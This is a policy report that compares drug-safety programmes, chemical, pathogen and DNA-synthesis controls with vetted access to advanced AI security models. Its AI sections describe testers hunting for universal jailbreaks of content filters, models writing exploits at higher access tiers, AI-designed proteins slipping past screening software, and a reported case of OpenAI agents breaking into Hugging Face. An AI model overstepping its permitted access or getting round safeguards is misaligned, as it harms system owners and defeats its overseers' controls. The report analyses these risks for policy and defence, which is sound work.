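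The inspector general's findings on FDA's supervision are harder to dismiss. Of the 49 assessments, 23 lacked information that FDA had asked for, and the agency had no power to punish manufacturers for leaving it out. Ten arrived late, which FDA could have punished, but it had taken no enforcement action since the programmes began. Of the 22 problems reviewers had found in earlier assessments, 19 were still there in the next one. The law also required FDA to evaluate the safe-use elements of at least one drug a year, but by the end of 2011 it had done so only once, for isotretinoin. In that evaluation, FDA and industry representatives struggled to reach a conclusion because nobody had recorded how people used the drug before the restrictions.

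### Why FDA ended two programmes in 2025

Clozapine treats schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can destroy so many white blood cells that an ordinary infection becomes fatal. Manufacturers had long kept separate patient registries, which FDA merged into a single REMS in 2015. Pharmacies could dispense the drug only after checking the patient's enrolment and blood count. The merged system had trouble from the start, and within two months FDA extended the certification deadlines so that patients would not lose access.

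A review that FDA announced in 2023 drew on medical literature, reports of side effects and studies of American patients. FDA (2025) explained in its safety notice on clozapine that the danger remained, and that it is greatest in the first months of treatment and never reaches zero. But since the drug's approval in 1989, doctors had come to understand the risk and blood tests had become part of normal care. Outside advisers agreed that patients still needed the tests but thought that reporting the results to a central system no longer made treatment safer. Patients and carers said the paperwork sometimes kept patients from getting the drug. According to FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025), the agency stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme on 24 February 2025, and the programme formally ended on 13 June.

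The same month, FDA ended the programmes for CAR-T therapies, in which a laboratory alters a patient's own immune cells to attack a blood cancer. The treatment can provoke a violent immune reaction or damage the nervous system. Hospitals had needed special certification and immediate access to tocilizumab, a drug that calms the immune reaction. In its notice on CAR-T therapies, FDA (2025) reasoned that specialists now knew how to manage these reactions and that reports of them had remained stable. It kept a warning on the label, daily monitoring for at least a week and a requirement that manufacturers follow patients for 15 years. Patients now have to stay near a health care facility for two weeks, down from four (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*). FDA expects the change to help people in rural areas most.

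In both cases, the hazard remained but users had learned to handle it. A programme can also become unnecessary because the hazard was smaller than it looked. The FDA restricted the diabetes drug Avandia over a link to heart attacks, then ended the programme in 2015 after a new analysis of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard treatments.

### Samples, rivals and the CREATES Act

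A company that controls distribution for safety reasons can also use that control against competitors. A rival seeking approval for a cheaper generic version needs samples of the original to show that the two products behave alike in the body. It normally buys these samples from a wholesaler. Under restricted distribution, wholesalers may have none to sell, and the original manufacturer can refuse to supply the rival, citing the safety programme.

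The 2007 law barred manufacturers from using safe-use elements to block generics, but it gave rivals no straightforward way to enforce the ban. Mylan sued Celgene in 2014 over samples of thalidomide and a related cancer drug, both restricted because of the risk of birth defects. The law also generally required brand and generic versions to share a safety programme, and manufacturers could drag out the negotiations over it. AJMC's *Study Criticizes FDA Safety Oversight of Rapid-Release Fentanyl* mentions a 2016 lawsuit in which a large group of states accused the manufacturer of Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, of failing to take part in a shared programme.

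The CREATES Act, which became law in December 2019, lets a generic company sue if it cannot buy enough samples on reasonable commercial terms. For a drug with safe-use elements, the company must first get FDA's authorisation, which requires adequate protections for anyone who will handle or take the samples in testing. The manufacturer then has 31 days to supply them. A court can order the sale, award legal costs and impose a penalty of up to the manufacturer's revenue from the drug during the delay. The Act also makes it easier for generic companies to run a separate but comparable safety programme.

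The CREATES Act did not end every tactic for using restricted distribution to hold back competitors. Jazz held a patent on the computer system behind sodium oxybate's central pharmacy and listed it with FDA, which can delay a rival's approval. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld an order to remove the listing because the patent covered a distribution system and not a way of using the drug. AI developers that choose who may use their best models could likewise shut out competitors. A rule like the CREATES Act would separate the question of whether a competitor can handle a model safely from whether the developer wants it to have access.

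### What carries over to AI

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, is the most detailed attempt to apply FDA's methods to AI. The institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts and concentrated on the riskiest class of medical devices, not on REMS. It recommends that general-purpose AI models pass an approval gate before release. Developers would have to prove safety, outside auditors would check their evidence, and regulators could demand more. The institute also warns that high compliance costs could favour large companies, that regulators may rely too much on industry's expertise, and that FDA tests products for narrow uses while a general-purpose model has no fixed use.

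REMS covers what happens after such a gate, and three of its features would transfer well to AI. First, FDA ties each condition to a named hazard, so patients on isotretinoin take pregnancy tests and patients on clozapine had blood tests. An AI developer could similarly ask for evidence of defensive security work before granting access to a model's hacking abilities, without requiring it of everyone else. Second, REMS programmes are assessed on a fixed timetable. This would work for AI provided that someone records misuse before the restriction begins and can compel the developer to supply data. Third, restrictions can be removed. Clozapine kept its restrictions for more than three decades after approval, which suggests that a programme needs a date on which its operator has to justify keeping it.

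Restriction is also easier for drugs than it would be for AI because patients usually want to avoid the harm that the programme guards against. Someone planning a cyberattack wants to cause harm and will lie on any form required for access. Half the patients in the fentanyl programme could lack the tolerance it required, even though most participants had no wish to deceive, so signed promises alone would not stop a determined attacker. Sodium oxybate is the closer parallel because some people seek it for misuse, and its programme relies on a pharmacy that checks records across all its patients.

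Drugs also run out, and isotretinoin patients have to return every month for more, so the programme can cut off supply within weeks of discovering a problem. A laboratory with a model's weights can use them indefinitely and copy them easily. If 200 laboratories hold the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 87%, and one leak is enough to supply everyone. If 200 patients each had a 1% chance of giving away a month's pills, about two would do so, and those pills would soon be gone. A programme that hands out weights would therefore fail at a leakage rate that is tolerable for a drug.

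Of the REMS requirements, the rule that a drug be given only in certain settings is the most similar to hosting a model. Slatko notes that for some drugs, staff watch patients after a dose so they can treat a dangerous reaction immediately. A developer that runs its own model can similarly intervene while it is being used. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants rules compelling developers and download sites to restrict or retire a model that causes harm, but these rules would work fully only for hosted models.

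This difference also affects how cautious a developer should be about ending a restriction. If deaths from clozapine rise, FDA can again require blood tests before patients receive their next supply. A developer that relaxes vetting for a hosted model can tighten it again just as easily, but it cannot restrict access to weights it has already published.

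## Licences and screening for chemicals, pathogens and synthetic DNA

Controls on chemicals, pathogens and synthetic DNA, unlike most REMS programmes, have to stop people who want to build a weapon or make an illegal drug, and who may lie about their purpose or try another seller. Governments limit who may buy a product, register the people who hold it, or ask sellers to check each order. The best evidence on outcomes comes from the illegal drug trade, where researchers can judge whether a control has worked by changes in price, purity and hospital admissions. Attacks with explosives or pathogens are too rare to allow a similar comparison.

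### Licences for explosives precursors

Explosives precursors are chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also be used to make bombs. The European Union restricted the public's access to them in 2013 but let member countries make exceptions. The European Commission (2018) found that the amount on sale to the public had since fallen, but it proposed stricter and more uniform rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* sets lower and upper concentration limits for the restricted chemicals. Anyone may buy a product below the lower limit. Member countries may license private buyers for products between the two limits, but not above the upper limit. The lawmakers reasoned that the public has almost no legitimate use for the strongest products, because weaker ones or other chemicals do the same job. According to the European Parliament, the restriction covers possession and use as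 well as supply. Sellers must also verify sales and report suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts.

The Commission's finding suggests that such rules reduce availability, but it does not show how many bombs they prevent. The concentration limits also depend on a dilute product being good enough for most private buyers. An AI developer can likewise offer the public a less capable model. But someone checking their own software for flaws needs much the same ability as an intruder, so a weaker model would often be inadequate for the people with the best reason to use it.

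### The 1995 shock to methamphetamine supply

In the 1990s, most illegal methamphetamine in the United States was made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Only large industrial plants can make these chemicals, and Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* puts the number of such plants at nine worldwide. Illegal producers therefore depended on a small legal industry that governments could regulate.

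In mid-1995, the US government shut down suppliers that were diverting these ingredients to illegal producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects in *The War on Drugs*.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
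| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people who had been arrested fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Restricting a product can therefore reduce some of its harms and leave others unchanged.

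Temporary effects can still be worth having. If the fall in hospital admissions faded steadily over the 18 months, the total reduction equalled the number of admissions that would normally occur in four and a half months. The effect wore off gradually, and some measures recovered much sooner than others, whereas the simple formula for AI assumed that restriction works fully until a substitute arrives and then stops working.

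Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general shift in drug use or hospital practice is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear how much of the effect came from the closures, because a federal law extending the controls to ephedrine tablets took effect the same year. Other researchers attribute nearly the same falls in purity, admissions and arrests to that law. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray count the law and the closures as separate successes in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, but the studies probably measured one drop in supply with at least two causes.

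Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to the small number of suppliers. In *It's hard to change a market*, Shostack quotes their warning that it might be difficult to repeat for cocaine and heroin, which have less centralised sources. Later research partly contradicts them. Giommoni and colleagues report that a 1989 US law on the chemicals used to process these drugs disrupted the heroin supply for two to five years and the cocaine supply for one to two. They think methamphetamine recovers faster because its producers can more easily change chemicals and move their operations. Having few suppliers makes a sudden disruption possible, but how long it lasts depends on the alternatives available to producers.

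### How producers found substitutes

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies covering 37 attempts to control drug-making chemicals, and judged 14 attempts effective.

| What the control targeted | Attempts | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Companies diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |

These figures are a rough guide because the studies used different measures of success. A law that reduced the number of small laboratories could count as effective even if the drug's price did not change. Also, most of the studies were about methamphetamine in the United States.

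US methamphetamine producers got around a series of laws restricting their ingredients by switching to whatever each law had left out. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, explain that a 1988 law covered the ingredients as bulk powder but exempted processed forms such as tablets. A 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets, and laws in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on medicines but exempted some kinds of packaging. Many producers eventually used ordinary cold medicine.

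Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of those medicines. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products out of reach. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of purchases to catch people who bought repeatedly. Federal rules followed in 2006.

Because states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with those that did not. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Production within the United States fell by only about 25%, because the laws mostly closed small laboratories. They found no rise in price after adjusting for quality, and no significant change in positive drug tests or drug arrests. Fewer laboratories meant less toxic waste, but people who wanted the drug could still get it.

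The replacement supply probably came from Mexico. Giommoni and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Freylejer and Orr estimated that the controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. But increased imports prevented 62% to 83% of the price rise that the controls would otherwise have caused.

A substitute lowers Δp in the earlier formula, which is the advantage that the restricted product gives an attacker over the best freely available alternative. A control can keep nearly everyone from getting a product and still prevent little harm if an alternative is nearly as good. The alternative can also be the same product bought in another country. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules on methamphetamine ingredients in 2009, organised groups bought the ingredients in neighbouring countries, and neither arrests nor poisonings fell.

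Controls work for longer when the alternatives are poor. After the 1989 law restricted one chemical used to process cocaine, US production and exports of a direct replacement surged in the early 2000s. A 2006 rule covered the replacement too. The price of cocaine in the United States then doubled, and the share of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little recovery for at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues want confirmation of an effect this large. The world's cocaine comes from South America, so if the 2006 rule caused the drop, other countries should have seen similar shortages.

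The early success against methamphetamine did not last. Samples that US authorities seized in 2022 had an average purity of 96.6%, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2025). *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the UN drugs office (UNODC), reports that global seizures of the drug tripled between 2014 and 2024 while seizures of its ingredients fell by 85%. UNODC attributes the contrast partly to larger production sites and moves to countries with weaker controls, and partly to changes in government reporting. Some producers also use chemicals designed to fall outside the official lists.

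### Registered laboratories and chemical plants

The United States also controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, requires laboratories that work with a listed pathogen or toxin to register, unless they qualify for an exemption. It assesses the security risk of individuals before they get access, inspects laboratories and tracks transfers between them. It denied access to 18 people in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025) and issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025.

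Two laws passed in 2002 require yearly reports to Congress on thefts, losses and releases of select agents and toxins, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) explains. A loss means that a laboratory cannot account for some of its material, and a release means that a worker was exposed or that material got past the main containment barriers. Laboratories reported eight losses and 193 releases in 2018, according to extracts from that year's report that the campaign group Judicial Watch published in *Records Reveal Safety Lapses Violations at US Labs*. The FBI found no link between any of the losses and crime, and none of the releases caused illness.

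Only 66 of the releases came from registered laboratories, and the other 127 came from unregistered sites. WorkTraining's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* summarises a government notice that counted at least 100 discoveries of listed material at unregistered sites since 2003. A register is most useful for supervising people willing to join it, and gives an incomplete picture of everyone else.

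The programme depends on physical inventories. If a vial is missing, the laboratory can notice and the FBI can investigate. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so checking that every authorised laboratory still has its copy would not detect the theft. Pathogens resemble weights more than chemicals do, because someone with a small sample can grow more. But copying a file is much easier than growing a pathogen, which requires living material, equipment and skill.

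Until 2023, the United States also supervised plants that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, describes the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme that began in 2007. Officials used the amounts and concentrations of chemicals at each site to identify about 3,200 high-risk facilities out of roughly 45,000. Those facilities had to meet 18 security standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. The programme also checked employees and unescorted visitors with access to sensitive areas against the government's terrorist watchlist.

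The vetting programme checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or one in about 38,000. The government spent around $500,000 a year on it for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, excluding companies' own spending. Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone planned an attack, and the number of matches leaves out anyone who never applied for a job because of the check.

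The law behind the programme expired in July 2023, and the programme had not resumed when GAO reported. Companies now decide how much security they need. They can check references and criminal records, but they cannot search the terrorist watchlist. GAO recommended that the government offer voluntary vetting, but the homeland security department disagreed. The government could have learned from the lapse by comparing security before and after it, but the responsible agency had not assessed the effects. Auditors could not use the old inspection data because the agency had not kept it in a reliable form.

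AI developers face the same difficulty when they vet users. A company can confirm that an applicant works at a real laboratory or security firm, but it may not know what an intelligence service knows about that person. Government help could therefore lower g, the share of attackers who get past the gate, particularly for the few models with the most dangerous abilities. The chemical programme suggests that such checks find very few people, so their value depends mainly on how much damage each person found could do and how many others the checks deter.

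### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes DNA to order can screen customers by checking who they are and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy. It can also screen sequences by using software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. The two checks work together because a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming if an unknown buyer ordered it.

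The US health department first issued guidance on these checks in 2010, but following it was voluntary. Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published in April 2024, researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from companies that followed its rules. The requirements include checking customers and sequences, reporting suspicious orders to the FBI, and keeping records, according to the summary *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

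An executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Legis1 (2026), a site that covers Congress, reports that they had done neither. In September 2026, on its page about the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department was still promising an update. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concludes that the 2025 order cancelled the funding requirement and left the future of screening uncertain.

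Even the 2024 framework would have left a large gap, because it did not bind buyers without federal funding. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to extend screening to these buyers in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

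The case for a common screening rule is partly commercial. A company that screens carefully pays for staff and software and may lose customers to one that does not. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory screening would protect responsible companies by shutting careless ones out of the large US market. A common rule would also be safer, because a buyer whose dangerous order is refused by most companies may still find one that accepts it.

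Screening software can also miss dangerous orders. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether it could recognise proteins that AI had altered. According to heise online's *Study*, they used an open-source AI tool to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, which missed thousands of them.

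The researchers then worked with the companies on improved software. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second test. The team used computer predictions and did not establish how the altered proteins would behave in reality, so the remaining 3% measures gaps in the software, not how many usable weapons could get through. One expert who commented for the Science Media Centre thought that recognising entirely new kinds of dangerous protein would be a significant challenge in future.

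This repair was possible because the companies make the DNA themselves and can update their checks before filling the next order. They could not have withdrawn DNA they had already shipped. Benchtop synthesizers, which let laboratories make their own DNA, weaken this advantage, much as publishing a model's weights does for an AI developer. A manufacturer can build screening into the machine but must then prevent the owner from disabling it. The 2024 framework covered these machines as well as DNA made to order.

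### What would have to hold for AI

Controls on chemicals, pathogens and synthetic DNA are most likely to work when there are few suppliers, attackers have no easy substitute, someone can count the material, and all sellers follow the same rules. A hosted model can meet these conditions in part, but model weights in circulation meet almost none of them.

| Condition | Model that its developer hosts | Weights in circulation |
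|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Largely true of the most capable models | Anyone with a copy can supply others |
| No easy substitute | True until a comparable open model appears | The weights are a substitute for hosted models |
| Countable quantities | The developer can count accounts and requests | Nobody can reliably count the copies |
| Common rules | Possible, but developers mostly set their own | One publisher outside the rules is enough |

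Training the most capable models takes so much money and computing power that only a handful of companies can do it, few enough for governments to regulate. The methamphetamine trade likewise depended on a small number of factories. But illegal producers needed new deliveries every month, so the 1995 closures had an effect quickly. Closing an AI company would not take its published weights away from anyone who already had them. Rules for these companies therefore have to take effect before the weights are published, and the companies also have to prevent the weights from being stolen.

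Substitution limits what even well-run access checks can achieve. Someone who fails a check for a hosted model can look for an open-weight one, much as US methamphetamine users turned to imports. The drug market took up to 18 months to recover, and hospital admissions were lower in the meantime, which is slightly encouraging for short restrictions. But the US retail laws mainly closed small laboratories and had less effect on organised producers. Checks on AI access might similarly deter an impulsive amateur but only delay a well-funded group.

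Some physical limits remain, because a large model needs suitable chips to run and governments can count chips. A shortage of chips limits how many requests an attacker can process at once, but does not stop them from keeping the weights.

Common rules would help most with hosted models. Without them, someone whose account is closed by one company can apply to another, just as a buyer can take a refused DNA order elsewhere. Companies could share warnings about suspicious customers, although this would require privacy safeguards and a way for people to challenge mistakes. A rule on releasing model weights would have to cover every developer able to publish a comparable model, including those abroad. One country's restrictions may achieve little when its neighbours still sell the product, as happened with methamphetamine ingredients in the Czech Republic.

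## Vetted access to advanced AI models

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began vetting people who wanted to use their most capable models for security work. A specialist hired by a bank to test its computers makes many of the same requests as a thief, so the companies try to find out who is asking and why. They also keep the models on their own machines, so these programmes combine vetting with hosting.

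In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is code that takes advantage of it, and a patch is the repair. Penetration testing, or red teaming, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find vulnerabilities before real attackers do.

### From application to removal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company decides. Nobody has to join for everyday work such as reviewing code or patching known flaws. Someone whose security work the models keep blocking goes through these steps:

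1. An administrator applies on behalf of the whole organisation. An independent researcher applies alone.
2. The applicant proves their identity. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.
3. The applicant describes the work and, for the higher tiers, provides evidence of already doing it.
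4. Organisations attest that they protect their accounts, for instance by replacing access keys at least every seven days.
5. Anthropic decides. It aims to take two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, and sets no target for the highest.
6. On most business accounts, the administrator turns on access for particular staff.
7. Anthropic monitors what members do and can narrow or withdraw their access if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

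| Tier | Who may apply | Permitted work | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

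Every tier forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Members may work only on their own organisation's code and systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. Members who serve customers without that approval can be removed.

The evidence for the middle tier is harder to fake than the signed statements in the fentanyl programme. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers documents it can check in a public register and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

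Checks at the lowest tier mostly establish identity. A passport is weak evidence of what someone intends, although people who have given their real name take a greater risk if they misuse the model.

Criminals can also gain access by stealing a member's account, so the programmes have strict rules on passwords and keys. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that are hard to obtain by deception. Anthropic's two higher tiers require organisations to run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic vets the organisation and relies on it to vet its employees, so a dishonest employee of a respectable firm may be the hardest attacker to keep out.

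Honest applicants may also be turned down. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company considers whether someone might pass the abilities on, or whether the laws where an organisation operates could force it to share access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps honest firms that sent the wrong document. The same rule lets an attacker apply three times in about three weeks, which makes the vetting less effective unless Anthropic compares new applications with old ones.

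OpenAI's procedure is similar. Individuals photograph a government ID for Persona, an identity-checking company. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations fill in a form and then complete a business check, also by Persona. OpenAI reviews each request, weighing the applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a trustworthy but obscure applicant could fail on this criterion.

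### What higher tiers unlock

A separate filter can block a request to a general-purpose model, or the model can be trained to decline it. A provider can relax either safeguard for vetted users.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example with three levels of access. When a user asked for an exploit for a published vulnerability, the standard GPT-5.5 declined and suggested harmless alternatives. With the access OpenAI gives verified defenders, the model wrote the exploit and instructions for using it, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, built a tool to attack the site and tried it on a local test system.

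The request to attack the live site contained no evidence that the user had permission. The most permissive model has to take such permission largely on trust, so protection at this level comes mainly from vetting and monitoring users.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the separate filters. Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to perform better on some security tasks. The company measured how often each model responded to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator privileges.

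| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused them. The test left out the ordinary defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so it doesn't show that Blue members get little help. An attacker who gets into Blue still meets refusals on the most dangerous requests, while one who gets into Red meets hardly any. Keeping down g, the share of attackers who get past the gate, therefore matters much more for Red than for Blue.

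Anthropic took a different approach in June, when it released one model under two names. It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone, with filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and requests aimed at training an imitation of the model. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the filters lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

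The filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most people had the full model for most purposes. This greatly reduces b, the benefit that legitimate users lose under restriction. But an average over all users doesn't show the effect on specialists. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) quotes an Anthropic manager who expected some legitimate security work to be rerouted too.

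This design also makes the vetting depend on the filters, because anyone who could reliably get past Fable's would have much of what Mythos offers without applying for it. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on nearly any request, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and hopes to make them slow and expensive enough that it notices them before anyone uses them widely.

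Anthropic relaxes a safeguard only when a member's work requires it. It keeps the biology filters on for security specialists, and its plan for biologists' access kept the cybersecurity filters on. This follows the same principle as REMS, in which each condition addresses a named hazard. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now directs biologists to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology, to vetted users.

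Vetting users does not protect against a model that goes beyond what they asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry both this risk and the risk of misuse. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was still investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. It now advises members to run such models in isolated environments and to specify which systems they may touch.

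### Two programmes that grew more alike

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, the forerunner of Daybreak, in February 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous for general release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the group at about 40 organisations, and Anthropic later counted roughly 50 initial partners. Also in April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

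The two companies also gave different reasons. OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria and did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In a separate action plan, it argued that limiting such models to a very small number of partners misses the main problem, because criminals will use whatever tools they can get and existing models already help them. In terms of the earlier formula, OpenAI is assuming that a new model adds only a little to attackers' chances and that defenders gain a great deal from wide access.

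Anthropic and OpenAI may have disagreed less than it seemed, because what is true of one model may be false of another. Anthropic was restricting a model that it thought would greatly help attackers. OpenAI later delayed its Astra model after safety tests found critical hacking abilities, as Axios reported in August. Even in April, users who had verified their identity still had to apply on a separate form for OpenAI's best security tools (Willison, 2026).

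In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best security tools, far more than it could select individually. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access.

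In October, Anthropic opened Mythos models to standard applications through all three tiers of its verification programme. Individuals with a paid account can apply for the lowest tier, so a single researcher who passes an identity check could now use the successor to the model Anthropic gave to about 40 organisations in April. The safeguards at that tier still block offensive work. OpenAI has added stricter account security to its wider programme. Neither company publishes an up-to-date number of members.

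Anthropic also shares some of a model's abilities without letting people give it instructions. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background for a fixed task. A customer of Claude Security, the company's scanning tool, selects code and gets a list of vulnerabilities with suggested patches, but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit.

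The tool could reach many small organisations that would never pass the checks for a higher tier. Its output needs careful handling, because attackers would also want a list of unfixed flaws in widely used software. Anthropic intends customers to use the tool on code they own, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic enforces that condition.

### Vulnerabilities found and patched

After about a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an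 older Claude model.

Mozilla's figure is the most useful of these because it counts repairs and includes a comparison. The comparison is rough, since the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have searched one harder than the other, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain without a much better model. Partners initially had to keep their findings confidential. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic dropped this condition, which makes it easier for outsiders to check such results.

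Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, far fewer flaws had completed the process than had entered it.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
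| Patched | 75 |

About 14% of the reported flaws had been patched. The reported flaws include some that Anthropic had not checked, which it sent directly to maintainers who had asked for them. Anthropic expected many more patches, because most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public. It also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers had made without announcing them.

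The number is also low because too few people are available to fix flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Restricting a model to defenders reduces harm only if they fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a tool within six to twelve months. Giving more organisations access to the model to search for flaws would do little to help a project whose volunteers already have more reports than they can handle.

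Customers fixed more flaws over a similar period with a model that was available to any business customer. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were fixing their own code, which is much quicker than reporting a flaw to a volunteer, and Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were. The comparison therefore shows little about which model is better, but it suggests that who owns the code and how much time they have can matter more than access to the most capable model.

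OpenAI pairs its models with human experts who test flaws and prepare patches for maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 findings in 65 open-source projects, with 661 patches written and 458 accepted. The ratio of about one accepted patch for every four findings is higher than Anthropic's in May, but the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI does not date its figures or break them down by severity. The 69% acceptance rate for patches is more informative, and suggests that maintainers find a finished repair much more useful than another warning.

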